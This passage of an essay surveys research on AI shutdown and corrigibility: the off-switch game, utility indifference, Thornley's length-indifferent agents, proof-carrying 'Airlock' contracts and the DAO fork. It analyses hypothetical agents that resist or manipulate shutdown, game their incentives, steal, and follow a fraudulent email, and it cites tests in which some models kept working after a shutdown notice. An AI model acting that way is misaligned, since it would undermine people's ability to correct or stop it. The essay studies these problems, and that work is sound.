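| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With these payoffs, the robot prefers waiting to acting as long as its confidence in the action is lower than her reliability as a judge of it. If it keeps learning what she wants and she doesn't become a better judge, it will eventually stop deferring to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. That seems right, but an overconfident robot would also stop deferring to an adult.

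They also give a formula for the case in which the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two choices, is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

where π is the probability that the person allows the action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well her decisions track the action's value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. As the robot becomes certain, the first term disappears. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot may have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

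Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also assume that the robot can learn about the action's value only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a later result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even well-meaning agents to resist shutdown. This is presumably because an agent that knows something the person doesn't may expect her to stop it by mistake.

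The switch in this game can make the robot much safer, but it isn't a commitment, because it never stops the robot from doing something it still wants to do. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the action is good, waits, and the fallible person switches it off. Her decision lowers that probability to about 0.31, so the robot now agrees that it should be off. A robot that would still disagree with her decision doesn't wait for it.

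The game also assumes the robot is trying to do what is best for the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that getting a machine to do this is a difficult open problem.

### What correction requires

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) consider machines whose goals may be wrong. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its programmers' attempts to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. Such an agent must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure breaks, the agent should repair it or tell the programmers. It must also preserve their ability to correct it when it changes itself or builds other agents.

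An agent that is uncertain about how to achieve its goal won't necessarily let people shut it down. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose goal is to maximize people's internal satisfaction. Its programmers expect that if it does something alarming, they can tell it how dissatisfied they are. The agent may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it will want to find out. But if the programmers try to turn it off to stop it from drugging people, it will still resist, because it is certain that satisfaction is the right goal.

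They don't think penalties for deception or for blocking the switch would be enough either, because the agent would have a reason to look for tricks that the penalties didn't cover. In their view, it would be unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". They want an agent that has no such incentive, and they start with a simple case, a button that tells the agent to shut down. The agent's goals should make it:

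- shut down when someone presses the button
- not try to prevent anyone from pressing it
- not press it itself or get someone else to press it
- build new agents only if they also obey shutdown commands
- otherwise pursue its normal goal

The second and third requirements conflict. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 to it, and there is a 0.5 chance that someone will press the button. The agent can manipulate people to reduce that chance to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. Either way, the effort lowers the value of its normal work to 9.

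| Value of shutting down on command | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9.7 | 15.3 |

An agent with a shutdown button tries to prevent people from pressing it if shutting down is worth too little to the agent compared with continuing its normal work. If shutting down is worth too much, the agent tries to get the button pressed. It leaves the button alone only when the two values are close, but the value of its normal work changes all the time. If an agent that started out indifferent won the lottery, continuing would become worth more to it than shutting down, and it would have a reason to prevent people from pressing the button.

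Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the value of shutting down to keep the two equal. In the version that Soares and colleagues examine, the value of shutting down after an action *a* gets the correction

f(*a*) = E[U_N | not pressed; *a*] − E[U_S | pressed; *a*]

where U_N scores the agent's normal work and U_S scores how well it shuts down. The agent then expects the same total value whether or not someone presses the button. It shuts down when told to, and it won't accept any loss in its normal work just to change the chance of a press.

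The correction creates two new problems. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machinery obey shutdown commands would take a little extra effort. The agent won't make that effort, because if someone presses the shutdown button and the machinery keeps going, the correction compensates the agent for the bad shutdown. The agent therefore gains nothing by preventing one, which violates the fourth requirement.

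The other problem is that the agent behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it can build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent's normal work is worth 10 if there is no press. The correction makes shutting down worth 10 as well, so the agent expects 10 either way and builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. They add that an agent that couldn't press the button itself might plan to do something destructive whenever it was disappointed, so that people would press it.

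They suspect a different way of reasoning about what would happen without a press might fix the coin problem, but they find the machinery problem harder. An agent that must preserve shutdown behaviour and otherwise pursue its normal goal still needs to know how much of that goal to sacrifice. If there is no limit, it may waste enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down. It also isn't clear what shutting down should mean for an agent halfway through constructing a building, since stopping all the machinery at once could endanger people nearby.

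None of their proposals met all five requirements. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five across a class of problems in which the agent can tamper with its own rewards or shut down. *Corrigibility Transformation* claims to turn any goal into one that meets four of the requirements, with an extension to cover the requirement about new agents.

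### Agents with no preference about how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a more recent proposal, motivated by a theorem that Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. If an agent's preferences meet a set of mostly standard conditions, it will try to prevent shutdown whenever it prefers what it expects if it keeps running, and try to cause shutdown whenever it prefers what it expects if it stops. Thornley therefore wants to train agents to have no preference between histories of different lengths. Such an agent might prefer making 20 paperclips in two days to making 18 in two days, but would have no preference between any two-day history and any one-day history.

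Having no preference between the two histories is different from valuing them equally. If an agent valued them equally, one extra paperclip in the longer one would make it prefer that history and give it a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley's agent still has no preference however many paperclips one adds.

Suppose people want to stop a paperclip-making machine after one day. The machine can use some of its resources to resist, which leaves it with two fewer paperclips but makes it likely to run for a second day.

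| | Total if stopped after one day | Total if it runs for two days | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 10 (probability 0.9) | 20 (probability 0.1) | 11 |
| Resist shutdown | 8 (probability 0.1) | 18 (probability 0.9) | 17 |

A machine that maximized the expected total number of paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's machine instead compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives it two more paperclips whether it runs for one day or two, so it allows shutdown. It behaves as if it couldn't affect how long it will run. The proposal has a large advantage over the off-switch game because it works even on a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

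Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested the idea on simple agents that move around a grid collecting coins. Their training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing histories of the same length. According to Thorstad, the agents learned to vary how long they ran and collected close to the maximum number of coins for each length.

Thorstad mainly objects that agents like this give up too much performance. In one of his examples, a game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that extends it by three. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects more coins, whereas Thornley's agent does so only about half the time. If the short game yielded one coin and the long one 100, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and Thornley's would average about 50. Yet both would get the maximum score for usefulness, because Cullen and colleagues compare an agent with the best it could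 have done in a game of the same length. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues are aware of this problem.

Thornley expects the random choices to stop once agents leave simple grids. In realistic situations every action leaves some chance of every length, so an agent can compare its options length by length, as the paperclip machine did. But he accepts that such an agent may be reckless. In his example, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. Working honestly gives it a 99% chance of staying in operation and earning another $100, while stealing gives it a 1% chance. Stealing earns a dollar more at each length, whether or not the agent stays in operation, so it steals, even though it can expect to make $100 by working and only $3 by stealing.

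Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about theft. This is a good reply if the agent's mistakes are small enough to fix afterwards, but it is less reassuring if the agent's first reckless act could do serious and lasting damage.

Thorstad also doubts that the shutdown problem is hard enough to justify the loss in performance. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an agent that would rather keep running might still stop when people urgently asked it to, because the request would be evidence that carrying on was dangerous. In tests by Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad discusses, three of thirteen models usually kept working despite a shutdown notice, and clearer instructions greatly reduced this. Thorstad thinks such results are weak evidence of how an agent would behave in a catastrophe.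 But his argument assumes that the agent cares at least somewhat about what people want, and Thornley's proposal was meant to work without that assumption.

### A check before every action

All of these proposals depend on the agent's preferences. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, put the constraint in a separate program, called the Airlock. The agent runs inside it and can affect the outside world only through it. To do something such as make a payment, the agent must supply a formal proof that the operation will keep to a contract. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the operation only if the proof is correct. Otherwise the agent gets an error message and can try something else.

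In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract caps spending at €2,000 including fees, lets the agent send the passport only to the consulate, and allows only hotels that an agreed AI model has rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 payment until the agent proves it has finished the job.

Suppose the agent has already committed €900 and wants to book a room that could cost up to €1,200. It would have to prove that the total stays within €2,000, but the total could reach €2,100, so it can't supply a valid proof. It could book a room that cost at most €1,100. In the session that Ciliberto and colleagues describe, the agent also tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The booking fails because the hotel has no rating yet. The agent requests a rating, gets a 5, asks again, and gets the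 same 5 from the record. Later an email tells it to send the passport to a different address, and its attempt to do so also fails. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the conflict of interest or the trick in the email.

For an operation with input *i* that starts from a state *s*, the central thing the agent has to prove is

for every *s*′, if D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) then C(*s*′)

where D describes every state that could arise during the operation and C is the contract's terms. The agent can't see everything, so its proof must cover every permitted starting state that is consistent with what it does see. It must also show that D covers the operation at all. Without that requirement, an operation for which D listed no possible states would pass automatically, since none of them could break the contract.

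The guarantee holds even if the agent is hostile, but only if the proof checker is sound, the Airlock isolates the agent, and the descriptions of the tools are accurate. If a hotel adds a charge that its description rules out, the family may pay more than €2,000 even though every proof was correct. A contract can also be badly written. For example, one that accepts any hotel with a rating of 7 will accept a noisy hotel if the photos and reviews earn it that rating.

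Most constraints get weaker as an agent becomes more capable, because it finds easier ways around them. A better agent can find proofs that a weaker one would miss, but if the checker is sound, no agent can prove a false statement. It would have to exploit a mistake in the assumptions, such as a bug in the Airlock's software. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent smarter than people might get around limits that seemed very solid to its makers, and that warning applies to these assumptions. As long as they are true, the contract is a commitment, because it stops the agent from booking the partner hotel even though the agent wants to.

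### The DAO and its unalterable code

Other people may still be able to revise a constraint that an agent cannot. The DAO (short for "decentralized autonomous organization") was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a blockchain (a record of transactions that many computers maintain together). Its code was supposed to do the work of managers. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in that code and, according to *Ethereum Block 1,920,000*, a page on Blockchain.com, drained more than 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency.

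Completed blockchain transactions are irreversible, even when they result from an attack, and Fortune (2016) reported that no authority could simply return the stolen money. A group of friendly hackers called Robin Hood tried to steal it back and partly succeeded. The only complete remedy was to change Ethereum itself. In *To fork or not to fork*, a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, Wilcke (2016) wrote that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make that decision, so the foundation was turning to the community.

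On 20 July 2016, a new version of Ethereum's software moved about 12 million ether from the contracts holding it to a recovery contract, from which investors could withdraw their money. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85% of miners, the operators whose computers add transactions to the record, were using the new version. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* instead gives 85% as the share of the vote among people who held ether. The figures measure different things, but both suggest broad support.

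Most of the people who ran Ethereum made this change by agreeing to use software that recorded the money as being somewhere else, without using The DAO's own rules. The attacker, an investor or the foundation couldn't have done this alone. Paul Dylan-Ennis, a lecturer in Dublin, told The Block that the "social layer" can overturn the technical one if consensus is strong enough.

Some miners refused to switch, because the flaw was in The DAO and not in Ethereum. They continued with the unchanged version, now called Ethereum Classic. According to Fortune, others felt that the change involved conflicts of interest and compromised Ethereum's basic principles. So whether the code could be changed depended on who was trying to change it and which version people kept using. Similarly, Boris Johnson couldn't set aside the two-thirds rule on his own in 2019, but a majority of MPs could.

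### When nobody can let go

A constraint that nobody can revise preserves any mistakes in it. If everyone had kept the old version of Ethereum, the flaw in The DAO's code would have cost its investors their money for good. In the travel example, suppose the consulate moves its visa office to a new address the day after the parties sign. The Airlock would reject the correct new address as it would a fraudulent one, and the family wouldn't get its visa. But the contract ends after 30 days, when the Airlock refunds the €300. An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last without letting the agent change the contract.

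The off-switch example shows roughly when a permanent ban is worth having. The robot's action was worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. A ban that nobody can lift is worth 0, whereas having a person decide each case is worth 5 on average if she is wrong one time in ten. If a bad outcome is worth −1,000 instead, the ban is much better. She wrongly allows a bad outcome in 4% of cases, which lowers the average value by 40, and allows a good one in 54% of cases, which adds only 5.4, for a total of −34.6. The two options are equal when a bad outcome is worth −135, or about −1,485 if she is wrong only one time in a hundred. So a permanent ban makes most sense where one wrong approval would be a disaster and nobody's judgment is good enough to rule it out.

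People harmed by an irrevocable rule also have nobody to appeal to. The DAO's investors got their money back because the sums were very large and most of the people running Ethereum were willing to step in. Someone who lost ten ether to a faulty program probably couldn't persuade them to step in again. But anyone who can grant relief may also grant it to people who don't deserve it. The seller in Schelling's example could offer money to the third party who held the buyer's bet, and an attacker could try to deceive or threaten whoever can override a machine's safeguards.

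Irrevocability is most dangerous when it applies to threats. A machine that can't back down from a threat may frighten others into giving way, but if they don't, it has to carry the threat out. Suppose it gains 10 if the threat works and loses 50 if it has to carry it out. The threat is then worth making only if the chance that it will work is more than five in six. That chance may be close to zero if the other side hasn't heard about the threat or, as in a commitment race, has already bound itself to ignore it. The loss of 50 also doesn't include the harm to the people threatened.

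A person with the power to call off the threat could prevent that harm. But if the other side expects her to use this power as soon as the threat fails, it can safely refuse to give in.
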